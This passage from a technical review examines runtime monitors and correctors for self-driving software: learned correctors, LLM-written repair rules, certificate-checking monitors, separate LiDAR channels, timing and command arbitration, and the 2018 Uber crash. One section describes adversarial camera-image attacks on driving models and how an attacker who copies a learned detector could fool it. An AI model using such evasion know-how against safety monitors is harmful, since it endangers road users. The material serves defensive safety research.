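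ADReFT also changed commands less. On a scale from 0 to 2, its average intervention was 0.77 for Roach and 0.72 for Pylot, compared with the rule-based method's 1.11 and 0.91. ADReFT took 3.4 milliseconds per scene.

Half of the test cases were crashes, so the results understate how much the newly failed runs would matter on a road. If Roach crashed in 1% of 10,000 such situations, ADReFT would prevent about 90 of the 100 crashes but, at the tested rate, make about 545 successful runs fail. It would prevent more failures than it caused only if Roach crashed in more than about 6% of cases. For the rule-based method, the threshold is about 5%. The rate of new failures is probably lower in ordinary driving, because the successful runs tested came from the same risky situations as the crashes, but the study doesn't measure it.

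Most of the benefit came from the first stage. With that stage alone, ADReFT prevented 87.5% of Roach's crashes but made 12% of previously successful runs fail. Adding reinforcement learning reduced these new failures to 5.5%. For Pylot, adding reinforcement learning raised the share of crashes prevented from 72% to 78.5% but increased new failures from none to 2.5%. Reinforcement learning without the first stage prevented only about a third of crashes, because the network learned to intervene as little as possible.

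The monitor detected about 80% of the moments labelled dangerous, but nearly half of its alarms came at moments labelled safe. The time-to-collision rule detected fewer than 10% of the dangerous moments. This comparison somewhat understates the rule's usefulness, because a method that reacts half a second before a crash misses most of the 3 seconds labelled dangerous but may still brake in time to help.

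#### New cases of the same kinds

Cheng and colleagues tested whether ADReFT worked beyond its recorded cases by running three automatic testing tools that searched for new crashes. The tools found far fewer crashes with ADReFT than without it, which is good evidence that the network had not just memorised individual crashes. But the tools searched the same five types of situation, so the results don't show how ADReFT would handle others, such as a roundabout.

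The simulator also gave both driving systems the true positions of other road users, so that every crash would come from a bad decision rather than a perception error. The 85% and 76% therefore don't measure how ADReFT would perform with a detector that misses objects.

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested a learned monitor without this advantage. Apollo processed simulated sensor data itself, so its perception errors remained. The monitor read messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules and predicted whether the car would crash within 3 seconds. It gave warnings but did not correct the driving.

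The researchers set the detector's threshold to allow false alarms in about 5% of safe moments. It detected 47% of dangerous moments when vehicles cut in on a highway and 76% at an intersection without protected turns. It did better than the alternatives, including one based on RSS. But only about a fifth of its highway warnings were correct, because dangerous moments were rare.

EvoEye then ran new variations of scenarios, focusing more on those where the monitor had been wrong, and retrained the monitor on the results. Retraining on about 50 new runs raised detection of dangerous moments in previously missed crashes from 25% to 40% on the highway and from 35% to 47% at the intersection. The monitor still missed more than half of the dangerous moments in these hard cases. The new runs and the test cases came from the same two kinds of situation.

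### Rules written by a language model

Unlike a trained corrector, *FIXDRIVE* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) produces rules that an engineer can read. It uses a language model to write them from records of bad driving. The rules are in μDrive, a small programming language designed to let passengers adjust how a car drives (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024).

A μDrive rule has a trigger, optional conditions, one or more actions and an optional event that ends it. The actions change settings in the planner, such as its cruising speed or following distance, but the planner still calculates the trajectory. Changing these settings requires more access than intercepting a message, and Wang and colleagues had to extend Apollo 9.0 so that outside software could do it.

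The language also needs a way to handle conflicts between rules. According to its formal definition, a new rule doesn't start if it would change a value set by a rule that is already active. For example, a rule setting the maximum speed to 30 km/h would have no effect while another rule set it to 40 km/h. This is tolerable for a passenger's preferences, but for safety rules the stricter value should normally apply.

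#### From a driving record to a rule

FixDrive starts with a driving record and the STL formula for the property that the car violated. Like REDriver, it scores longer and longer parts of the record. The violation occurs when the score first reaches zero or less, and the near miss when it first falls to a chosen threshold. For a speed limit of 60 km/h and a threshold of 5, the near miss occurs at 55 km/h and the violation at 60.

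FixDrive sends GPT-4 Turbo a picture of the traffic at each of these moments, together with the text of the law, the weather, the time between the pictures and the planner's current settings. The model has to answer in a fixed format, which ensures that every rule is valid μDrive code. A valid rule can still be unsafe. For example, μDrive has an action that sets whether the planner obeys traffic signs.

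In one scenario, Apollo turned at a green light without giving way to a vehicle going straight, and they collided. FixDrive produced this rule, shown here with explanations on the right:

```
rule "S1 rule1"
trigger     always
condition   front_vehicle_closer_than(10)    # metres
then        follow_dist(10)                  # gap when following
            yield_dist(15)                   # gap when giving way
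            overtake_dist(20)                # gap when overtaking
            obstacle_stop_dist(10)           # gap when stopping
            obstacle_decrease_ratio(1)       # how much to slow down
end
```

The same repair included a second rule about stopping further from red lights, although the light in this accident was green. An engineer can notice and remove an irrelevant rule like this, but doing the same with a behavior stored in a network's weights would be almost impossible.

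#### Results in eight scenarios

Sun and colleagues tested FixDrive on eight scenarios that Apollo usually failed. For each, they generated 20 repairs and tested them in the simulator.

| Scenario | Runs passed by Apollo | Runs passed with REDriver | FixDrive repairs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on green without giving way | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Turning left at a stop sign without giving way | 0% | 0% | 50% |
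| Entering a junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Entering a junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Stopping behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Driving too fast in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Approaching a jammed junction | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Getting stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% |

Sun and colleagues report a 100% pass rate for FixDrive in every scenario, but this counts only repairs that had already worked in that scenario. On average, only about half of the generated repairs worked. Still, FixDrive found a working repair for every scenario, including four where REDriver never succeeded. REDriver relies on Apollo's predictions during the drive, so it couldn't reverse a decision based on a wrong prediction that another vehicle would stay out of the way.

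Success also depended on the near-miss threshold. Of the seven values tested, only a threshold of 15 led to a working repair in all eight scenarios within ten attempts. The researchers chose this value using the same scenarios, so other failures might need a different one.

A better test of side effects used 269 official Apollo scenarios on three maps. With all 22 repair programs active, Apollo finished 253 scenarios, compared with 244 without them, and had eight accidents instead of nine. The programs don't seem to have disrupted normal driving. But Apollo rarely crashed in these scenarios, so the test provides little evidence that the programs prevent unfamiliar crashes.

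#### Cost, and why the work is offline

Each suggestion cost at most $0.08, and analysing a violation took less than 15 minutes. Generating all 20 suggestions would cost about $1.60 and simulating them would take more time, but this is still very cheap compared with paying for an engineer's time.

The language model took between 9 and 23 seconds to answer, far too long for a moving car to wait. It also gave different answers to the same question, many of them wrong. Querying the model offline avoids the delay and lets developers reject bad rules before they reach a car. While the car is driving, the software only has to check triggers and change settings.

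### Revising the system around a frozen model

*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended offline repair from planner settings to the program code around a driving model, whose weights stay fixed. A vision-language model identifies tasks such as merging or passing an obstacle, and hand-designed "skills" can then control the speed, the steering or the navigation instructions. During a merge, for example, a skill may control the speed while the driving model steers. A safety filter checks the combined command.

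Between versions, AI coding agents study driving records, change the skills or the rules that coordinate them, and test the result. One revision required the system to yield to pedestrians along its planned path, not just those directly ahead. This matters in turns, because a pedestrian near the exit may not be in front of the car yet.

The next table shows Driving Scores for the AutoMoT model, alone and with ROSE-Drive. The coding agents did not use the held-out routes to make revisions.

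| Benchmark | All routes | Development routes | Held-out routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive v0.0.3 | 89.7 → 97.7 | 76.3 → 97.4 | 97.6 → 97.9 |
| Bench2Drive v0.0.4 | 84.3 → 97.7 | 76.8 → 95.6 | 87.2 → 98.4 |
| Fail2Drive | 74.8 → 87.4 | 65.6 → 79.0 | 79.5 → 91.8 |

On the first benchmark, almost all of the improvement came from routes used in development. AutoMoT had little room to improve on the held-out routes because the researchers had put many of its difficult cases in the development set. The held-out gains of 11 to 12 points on the other two benchmarks are more convincing.

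The researchers also tested ROSE-Drive on a fourth benchmark, Longest6, which they had not used during development. AutoMoT scored 25 alone and 36, 44 and 52 with three successive versions of ROSE-Drive. A second model, SimLingo, rose from 22 to 36, 39 and 47, although part of its first gain may come from the LiDAR that ROSE-Drive added to its cameras. Revisions made on other routes therefore improved driving on new ones too. Neither ADReFT nor FixDrive tested this as thoroughly. But a score of 52 out of 100 still reflects many faults, and all the driving was in simulation.

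On 62 Bench2Drive routes, the safety filter with extra perception raised AutoMoT's score from 83.7 to 87.0, while the full system reached 99.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from helping the model complete difficult manoeuvres, which the filter can't do because it can only slow the car. The 62 routes came from the benchmark used to develop the first version, so the 99.8 probably overstates what the system would achieve elsewhere.

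### Learned and written corrections

Learned monitors often lose accuracy in new surroundings. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) tested several monitors on indoor robots in a building not used for training, and all of them did worse there. A network trained on labelled collisions failed to generalise. A monitor given descriptions of known types of failure did best, which suggests that written knowledge can help learned monitors too.

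A hand-written corrector can also cover more situations than the simple time-to-collision rule that Cheng and colleagues compared with ADReFT. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) predicts the movement of the car and nearby road users for 3 seconds, using a vehicle model for the vehicles among them. If several recent plans would lead to a collision or run a stop signal, or if the car is stuck, a hand-written planner takes over and looks for a way around the obstacle. It returns control to the driving model after a series of safe predictions. ARGUS prevented 64% of violations across three end-to-end driving models. The driving systems and tests differed from ADReFT's, so the two results can't be compared directly, but this one suggests that ADReFT's large lead over the time-to-collision rule may not extend to other written rules.

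Neither ADReFT nor ROSE-Drive has a proof that its corrections are safe, and Sun and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that every FixDrive suggestion will work. ARGUS, which is written by hand, also has only experimental results. To get a guarantee, a developer could use the learned corrector as the advanced controller in Black-Box Simplex. The corrector might also prevent crashes that the Simplex check doesn't cover, but the evidence for that would have to come from testing.

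## When the monitor is given a wrong picture of the road

Cheng and colleagues gave ADReFT the true positions of all road users, which ruled out errors in detecting them. Such errors can cause every enforcer described so far to fail. If perception misses a pedestrian, a correct check can still approve a plan that hits that pedestrian.

### One missed pedestrian

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s and a pedestrian is crossing the road 30 metres ahead. One rule requires the car to stay more than 2 metres from every pedestrian. The detector misses the pedestrian, so the object list is empty. The planner reads the list and keeps the car at 12 m/s. The enforcer reads the same list, so it has no pedestrian to calculate a margin for and forwards the plan.

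The car had enough room, since braking at 4 m/s² would have stopped it in 18 metres. If the detector found the pedestrian only when 8 metres remained, the car would still hit them at 4 m/s, even braking at 8 m/s².

The detector has missed an obstacle, but every component after it has worked correctly. Black-Box Simplex would accept "hold speed" because the car could still stop before any listed obstacle, and a repair system would leave the command unchanged. Their proofs remain valid, but they apply to the predicted trace, in which the road is empty. The car's log would show that the plan passed its safety check.

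Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar chain of errors for a robot near a hidden obstacle in *Towards Safe World Models*. The robot loses track of the obstacle, predicts a clear path and chooses it. The delay in acting then leaves too little time to stop.

Driving systems have also missed objects in real crashes. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal collisions that had public investigation reports. In three of them, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ignored her as a result. The researchers caution that these faults did not necessarily cause the crashes.

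### Three demands on a monitor

An obvious remedy is to give the monitor its own, simpler perception. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, considered this and decided that it would not work for self-driving cars. They argue that a monitor needs three properties:

- It is verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for engineers to prove it correct or test it exhaustively.
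- It is tolerant, meaning that it intervenes only when the proposed action is a real risk.
- It is sensitive, meaning that it prevents collisions across a wide range of normal conditions.

Falling snow makes it hard for a monitor to catch every obstacle, avoid needless braking and stay simple all at once. Snowflakes reflect LiDAR beams, so a simple monitor might ignore close reflections unless they make up more than 10% of the points. It would then miss a motorcycle that accounts for less than 10%. Lowering the threshold to catch the motorcycle would make the car brake for snow on an empty road. A good snow filter could solve both problems, but the monitor would then contain complicated software that is hard to verify.

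Each existing system lacks at least one desired property. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision. RSS can be both tolerant and sensitive, but only if it relies on the car's full perception system.

Verifying that perception system is not a realistic alternative, because nobody has a precise specification of which pixels make up a pedestrian, and proofs take a lot of work even for ordinary software. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose proof took 25 to 30 person-years.

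The argument for the three-way conflict rests on examples rather than a proof. A better sensor or a simpler filter could weaken it, and its strength also depends on how many needless stops people will accept.

### Making the main system supply the evidence

Certified Control leaves the difficult work to the main driving system, which nobody has to trust. With each proposed action, this system sends the monitor a certificate containing sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The monitor only checks the certificate, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding it.

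The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the main system can choose which readings to include but cannot alter them. In the LiDAR version, each reading is physical evidence that the straight line from the sensor to the reflecting point is empty. To continue ahead, the car needs a set of points that passes three tests:

```
distance:  every point is at least one stopping distance away
spread:    the points reach all four edges of the lane's cross-section
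density:   neighbouring points are no further apart than fixed limits
```

These tests would catch the missed pedestrian. Suppose the stopping distance is 18 metres, the spacing limits are 0.2 metres sideways and 0.3 metres vertically, and the pedestrian is 15 metres away and 0.5 metres wide. Some beams hit the pedestrian and produce points at 15 metres. If the certificate includes those points, it fails the distance test. If the main system leaves them out, perhaps because its detector misclassified them as noise, they leave a hole about 0.6 metres wide at the stopping distance, and the certificate fails the density test.

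Snow doesn't cause this problem if it is sparse. The main system removes the points it identifies as snowflakes, and the remaining points are still close enough together.

The safety proof uses the fact that if neighbouring points on a line are at most a distance δ apart, any stretch longer than δ contains at least one of them. An obstacle wider and taller than the limits would therefore have blocked at least one beam in the certificate, and that beam could not have returned a point beyond the obstacle. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used a solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

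#### Confetti, cables and tape

The researchers tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model race car. When they dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, the monitor still accepted certificates if the road was clear. They then altered the main system so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables representing fallen branches. The monitor rejected the certificates because of the holes that this filtering left.

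The monitor had 32 lines of code, and the main system's filter had 2,162, almost 70 times as many. But the researchers wrote only 98 of the filter's lines, and the other 2,064 came from general-purpose libraries. A production perception system would be far larger, so the small test probably understates the benefit for a real car.

A second certificate covers lane markings. The monitor checks that the proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart, and visible in the signed camera image. On recorded drives with openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, the monitor caught several wrong lane lines, although openpilot corrected each one within a few seconds. The monitor also rejected correct lines when the paint had faded or queuing cars hid the markings. Each check took about 0.18 seconds, which the researchers consider too slow for a production car.

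A lane line can look right in the image and still be false, for instance when sunlight reflects off a concrete barrier. A third certificate therefore adds LiDAR points to show that the line lies on the ground. In a test, the monitor correctly rejected one strip of tape that was raised on a platform. However, the monitor had to rely on the main system's calculation of where the ground was.

#### What a certificate leaves out

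The LiDAR certificate does not rule out a thin pole or a slanting object that fits between the points. It also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so the car will still sometimes stop needlessly. It covers only the lane ahead at that moment, so a pedestrian on the kerb who is about to step out doesn't affect it.

A bug in the main system can also prevent it from producing a valid certificate when the road is clear. The monitor then intervenes, which is reasonable if stopping is safe but risky on a fast road. Jackson and colleagues describe individual cases but give no rates of missed obstacles or false alarms, so the tests show that the design can work, though not how often it would stop a car in traffic.

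The approach also requires the main system to supply evidence for its decisions, so an end-to-end driving model that outputs only a trajectory would need an additional component to select the points.

### Other ways to catch a perception error

The other main remedies differ in which errors they can detect and in what happens when they are wrong.

| Remedy | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses | Effect of a false alarm |
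|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sensor channel | Objects the main detector missed | Objects too small for the second sensor, faults that affect both sensors | Braking for snow or rubbish |
| Voting between models | A mistake by one model | A mistake most of them share | Loss of a correct model |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Scenes unlike the training data | Mistakes in ordinary scenes | A needless stop or a switch to simpler perception |
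| Wider uncertainty margins | Wrong positions and speeds | Objects missing from the list | Braking for people who stay on the pavement |

#### A separate sensor channel

Perception Simplex clusters the LiDAR points with a geometric algorithm and no neural network. The algorithm doesn't classify objects, because a car has to avoid a solid obstacle whatever it is. It processed about 170,000 points in 40 milliseconds on a small onboard computer.

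The simple algorithm also makes it possible to state what the channel can detect. Bansal and colleagues give an example of such a rule, in which the channel always detects an obstacle if:

```
height ≥ a · distance + b
```

The constants a and b depend on the LiDAR. If a is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres, the channel detects an obstacle 0.5 metres tall from 40 metres away. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car can drive at up to 19 m/s and still stop in time. For an obstacle 0.3 metres tall, the detection distance falls to 20 metres and the safe speed to about 13 m/s. Engineers can therefore calculate a speed limit that accounts for missed objects.

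This design is close to the one Jackson and colleagues rejected, and their objection still applies, because a simple geometric channel may brake for snow. The guarantee also holds only under stated conditions, including that messages always arrive on time. Bansal and colleagues tested the response in simulation by removing obstacles from the main detector's output.

The neuro-symbolic guard's radar channel follows the same idea, but it looks for obstacles only along the network's planned path. Fully independent channels are hard to build. If two channels each miss 1 pedestrian in 100 for unrelated reasons, together they miss about 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as heavy rain, that rises to about 1 in 1,000. Because of such shared failures, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, recommends testing safeguards both individually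 and together.

#### Voting and unfamiliar scenes

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) combine several remedies in *Connected Dependability Cage* and have tried their monitors on real vehicles. A voting mechanism excludes any perception model whose output differs too much from the others. When a second monitor detects an object unlike those in the training data, it switches the car to a geometric LiDAR method. Both also trigger a recording for later retraining.

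If every model misses an ordinary-looking pedestrian in the dark, neither monitor raises an alarm, because the models' outputs agree and the scene doesn't seem unfamiliar. The LiDAR method might have detected the pedestrian, but the car switches to it only after an alarm. Perception Simplex avoids this problem by comparing its two channels continuously.

#### Wider margins

An enforcer can also enlarge each object's box to allow for measurement errors. An extra metre around a pedestrian covers a position error of half a metre. Enlarging boxes doesn't help if the system misses a pedestrian, because there is no box to enlarge.

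The margins also grow with time. If a pedestrian's speed is uncertain by 1 m/s in any direction, the predicted position is uncertain by 3 metres after 3 seconds, almost the width of a lane. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that probabilistic safety limits are difficult to extend to long plans, and recommends that monitors allow for delays in sensing, computing and braking.

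#### What false alarms cost

False alarms can make driving slower and less safe. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added emergency braking to a version of LMDrive, a driving model that takes written instructions. The car braked whenever its time to collision fell below 2 seconds. Its driving score dropped from 32.5 to 22.0 because it kept stopping and restarting until the test ended the route. Its score for avoiding infractions also fell, from 0.75 to 0.66, where 1 means no infractions.

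### Deliberately altered camera images

An attacker can create the same kind of false picture on purpose. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) altered the camera images of two end-to-end driving models in the CARLA simulator. In the worst cases, Transfuser's driving score on one route fell from 100 to 0.13, and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Altering only about two images a second sometimes caused serious failures.

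Both models failed even though their other sensors, including LiDAR, were untouched. An extra sensor gives limited protection if the same network merges its data with the false images. The exact scores are less informative because all the tests used one route and Interfuser sometimes scored higher with altered images than with normal ones.

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) used altered images to make four planners choose unsafe trajectories, with collision rates of 26% to 51%. None of the planners had a safety filter checking its output. A filter could have rejected some of these trajectories, but only if it did not rely on the same images to perceive the road.

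#### Detecting the alterations

Sahu and colleagues also trained a detector to find inconsistencies between three overlapping cameras and between successive images. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample. An earlier detector, CyberDet, reached 98.1%.

The perfect result is narrow because the test used the same three types of alteration that the detector had trained on. When the researchers instead looked for any image that differed from normal ones, only blurred images stood out, and only partly. The other two types were mixed in with normal images.

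The test also contained only 1,780 normal samples. None of them caused a false alarm, but the true rate could still be about 0.17%, or two false alarms a minute at 20 images a second. The researchers leave the car's response to an alarm for future work.

#### An attacker who knows the monitor

Sahu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They argue that evading it with physical interference would require very precise signals, but they did not test this. A learned detector is a neural network, so an attacker who can copy it can look for images that fool both the detector and the driving model. Keeping the detector secret offers little protection, for the same reason that obfuscated gradients do not make a model robust. Voting between camera models has a similar weakness, because attacks can transfer between models.

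Defences based on physical measurement should be harder to defeat, because an attacker who knows exactly how a LiDAR channel groups its points still has to change what the LiDAR measures. The attacker could look for objects too thin to detect, but engineers know about those in advance from the stated detection limits.

Cryptographic signatures protect against a different attacker, one who controls the driving software. Jackson and colleagues tested four malicious versions of the lane-keeping software, which sent false lane lines, modified images, old images or nothing, and the monitor detected all four. It rejected images more than 0.8 seconds old and stopped the car if no certificate arrived. But a signature proves only that the sensor produced the reading, so if someone causes the sensor itself to produce a false reading, the sensor signs that too.

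None of these defences prevents an attacker from causing false alarms. Anyone who can make the monitor reject safe plans can stop the car, possibly in a dangerous place.

### Comparing a model's reasoning with its plan

Monitors can also use the written explanations that some recent driving models produce for each plan. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA, writes a short piece of reasoning and then outputs a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) built monitors that check whether the trajectory carries out the stated manoeuvre. If the stated manoeuvre is a stop and the trajectory only slows down, the monitor raises an alarm.

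The comparison is difficult because the text refers to lanes and the trajectory is a list of coordinates. In one example, the model's text described the car moving left around a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The road curved right, and the car moved left relative to the lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

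Yu and colleagues tested three designs on 100 examples and scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The simplest design translated the text and the trajectory into fixed labels, compared them, and scored 0.38. The second gave the text and coordinates to an AI model that judged whether they matched, and scored 0.56 to 0.62 depending on the model. The third also gave the model the car's position relative to its lane, and scored 0.65 to 0.82.

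People had labelled 26 of the 100 plans inconsistent and 9 unsafe. The table shows the results of the third design.

| Judge | Inconsistent plans flagged (of 26) | Consistent plans flagged (of 74) | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) | Typical time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 |
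| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 |

A new plan arrives every 0.1 seconds, and only Jev, which chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, comes close to checking each one. It also raised the most false alarms. Requiring two alarms in a row increased the share of Qwen's alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of inconsistencies it found from 88% to 60%.

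#### Why consistency does not prove safety

A mismatch between a plan and its reasoning is a useful warning sign. Of the 26 inconsistent plans, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of the consistent ones. But many inconsistencies were harmless, and a monitor that caught every inconsistency would still have missed two of the nine unsafe plans. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, five matched their reasoning.

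The reasoning can also be wrong. The 100 examples were left from a set of 150 after the researchers removed 50 with unreliable reasoning. In 43 of those 50, the text included claims that the images did not support, such as placing a vehicle ahead when it was in the next lane. Reasoning about lane changes was reliable in only 16 of 42 cases. Almost half of the 17 unsafe plans in the full set were among the removed examples, so the monitors never had to judge them. People screened the examples by hand, but a car would need to do this automatically.

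If Alpamayo missed the pedestrian in the first example, it might write that it would keep its speed because the road was clear, and then output a trajectory that did so. The text and the trajectory would match because both come from the same mistaken view of the road. The monitors might instead help when the model interprets the scene correctly but plans the wrong movement. Yu and colleagues tested them only on recorded plans, so it is unknown whether acting on their alarms would make driving safer.

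#### Checking the plan against the route

The direction-conflict monitor that Li and colleagues tested compares the driving model's predicted trajectory with the command from a separate route planner. As the car approaches a left turn, the last predicted point must lie more than 20 degrees to the left of the car's heading. The check is off inside the junction because, once the car is turning, the correct path is almost straight relative to its heading. A second check detects when the car applies the throttle but does not move. If either check finds a problem, a rule-based controller takes over for at least a second.

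Neither check raised an alarm in 96 logged route runs, so the test provides no evidence that the monitor can catch a real error. Adding the monitor still lowered the model's driving score from 40.5 to 35.7 when the model received more detailed descriptions of the scene.

Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the software around the monitor, which capped steering at 0.8 and throttle at 0.9 even when the checks passed. The more detailed descriptions led the model to steer more sharply around hazards, and the cap limited those manoeuvres. The confidence intervals of the two scores overlap slightly, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

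## Timing, authority and several monitors in a running vehicle

An enforcer in a real car shares processors, messages and brakes with the rest of the driving software. Even the right correction may arrive too late, or another component's command may replace it.

### The time budget

At 15 m/s, a car covers 1.5 metres in 100 milliseconds. REDriver's slowest check and repair took 12 milliseconds, during which a car at that speed covers 0.18 metres.

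*Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) reports reaction times of 40 to 65 milliseconds for a monitor in a simulator, below the paper's 100-millisecond limit for safe operation.

The rest of the vehicle adds longer delays. According to Autoware's */control/command/control_cmd* page, the controller calculates a command every 30 milliseconds and assumes the steering takes 240 milliseconds to begin responding.

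| Source of delay | Time (ms) | Distance at 15 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| REDriver's slowest check and repair | 12 | 0.18 |
| One control period in Autoware | 30 | 0.45 |
| Slowest reaction of the traffic-light monitor | 65 | 0.98 |
| Wait between Autoware's object lists | 100 | 1.5 |
| Lin and colleagues' average repair | 114 | 1.7 |
| Steering delay assumed in Autoware | 240 | 3.6 |

An enforcer has to account for all the delays in its correction. Stopping from 15 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 18.75 metres, and a total delay of 0.4 seconds adds another 6 metres. A guarantee has to use the longest possible delay instead of the average. A few per cent of Lin and colleagues' repairs took 200 milliseconds or more.

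Delay can also remove every safe option at a traffic light. When the light turns yellow, two distances matter:

```
stopping distance = speed · delay + speed² / (2 · braking)
passing distance  = speed · length of the yellow phase
```

A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds needs 42 metres to stop. It can cover 45 metres during a 3-second yellow phase, so if it is between 42 and 45 metres from the line when the light turns yellow, it can either stop in time or reach the line before the light turns red. If the delay doubles to 0.6 seconds, the stopping distance rises to 46.5 metres, and a car between 45 and 46.5 metres away is in what traffic engineers call the dilemma zone, where it can neither stop at the line nor reach it before the light turns red.

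Aniculaesei and Elhajji built their monitor for this problem. In simulated tests at 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the car never broke the traffic-light rules. But their reaction times only cover speeds up to 13 m/s (47 km/h), and the system had trouble telling the relevant light from its neighbours at distances under 25 metres.

### Late and out-of-order messages

Autoware's vehicle interface applies the command that arrived last, even if one that arrived earlier has a newer time stamp. Suppose the controller sends a throttle command at 10.00 seconds and an enforcer sends a braking command at 10.02. If the throttle command doesn't arrive until 10.03, it replaces the braking command.

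An integrator can prevent this by routing the controller's commands through the enforcer, so that only the enforcer sends commands to the vehicle. If both send commands directly, the message rate roughly doubles, but Autoware's rate monitor doesn't detect rates that are too high.

Sending a correction straight after the original command can also fail. Autoware.Auto's *vehicle interface prior art* describes an Apollo interface that ignored messages arriving too soon. Such an interface could discard a correction sent a few milliseconds after the original command. The note is old, so current versions of Apollo may behave differently.

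Missing commands are easier to detect. Autoware's specification requires an emergency stop if commands arrive too rarely for the car's speed. Autoware's rate monitor gives a warning below 5 messages a second, and an error below 1 a second or after a full second without a message. These limits are far below the normal rate of 33 messages a second, so a controller that slowed to 6 commands a second would cause no warning, although a car at 15 m/s would travel 2.5 metres between commands.

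The enforcer's inputs can be out of date too. If it checks a new plan against an object list that is 200 milliseconds old, a cyclist riding towards the lane at 5 m/s has moved 1 metre closer since the list was made. The enforcer can use the time stamps to estimate each object's current position and reject lists older than a set limit. But the estimate assumes that each object kept the same speed and direction, so older lists need wider margins.

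### Testing over many runs

The order of messages can change from one run to the next, so a repair that works once may later fail in the same traffic situation. Suppose a repair fails in 5% of runs because the plan sometimes reaches the enforcer before the latest traffic-light message. There would still be a 36% chance that twenty test runs all succeed.

If the runs are independent, an engineer needs 59 without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1%.

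Running the modules in a fixed order, as Cheng and colleagues did with Pylot, is a good way to find errors in the correction itself, but it can't show whether the correction still works when messages arrive in a different order. A second set of tests could delay messages and let the modules run freely.

### Which command wins

The planner, the enforcer and an emergency brake may request different actions, so some component has to choose between them. A simple rule is to apply the strongest braking request, but then any false alarm can stop the car. The rule also has no equivalent for steering, where one monitor may request a left turn and another a right turn.

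A fixed priority is clearer, but it can cancel a good correction, as when Apollo's stop command overrode REDriver's repaired plans at the T-junction.

Autoware's command gate selects one command source and then applies its limits. An enforcer's emergency swerve therefore passes through the same filter as an ordinary steering command, and the filter may weaken it. After a change of source, the turn signals, hazard lights and gear keep their old settings until the new source sends its own. An emergency controller that sent only steering and braking commands could therefore leave the wrong turn signal on.

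Another Autoware package, *autoware_control_command_gate*, includes a built-in stop command as one of its sources, so the gate can stop the car without waiting for a command from another module.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the driving software did.

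| Time before impact (s) | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The classification alternates between unknown object and vehicle |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software plans to steer around an unknown object partly in the lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software predicts a collision and begins to suppress its braking |
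| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software detected the pedestrian early but never classified her correctly. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

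Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software withheld braking while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

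After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking as hard as possible to make the impact less severe.

The Volvo's factory collision warning and emergency braking were off because Uber's system deactivated them whenever it was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was done because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to assign priority if both systems requested braking.

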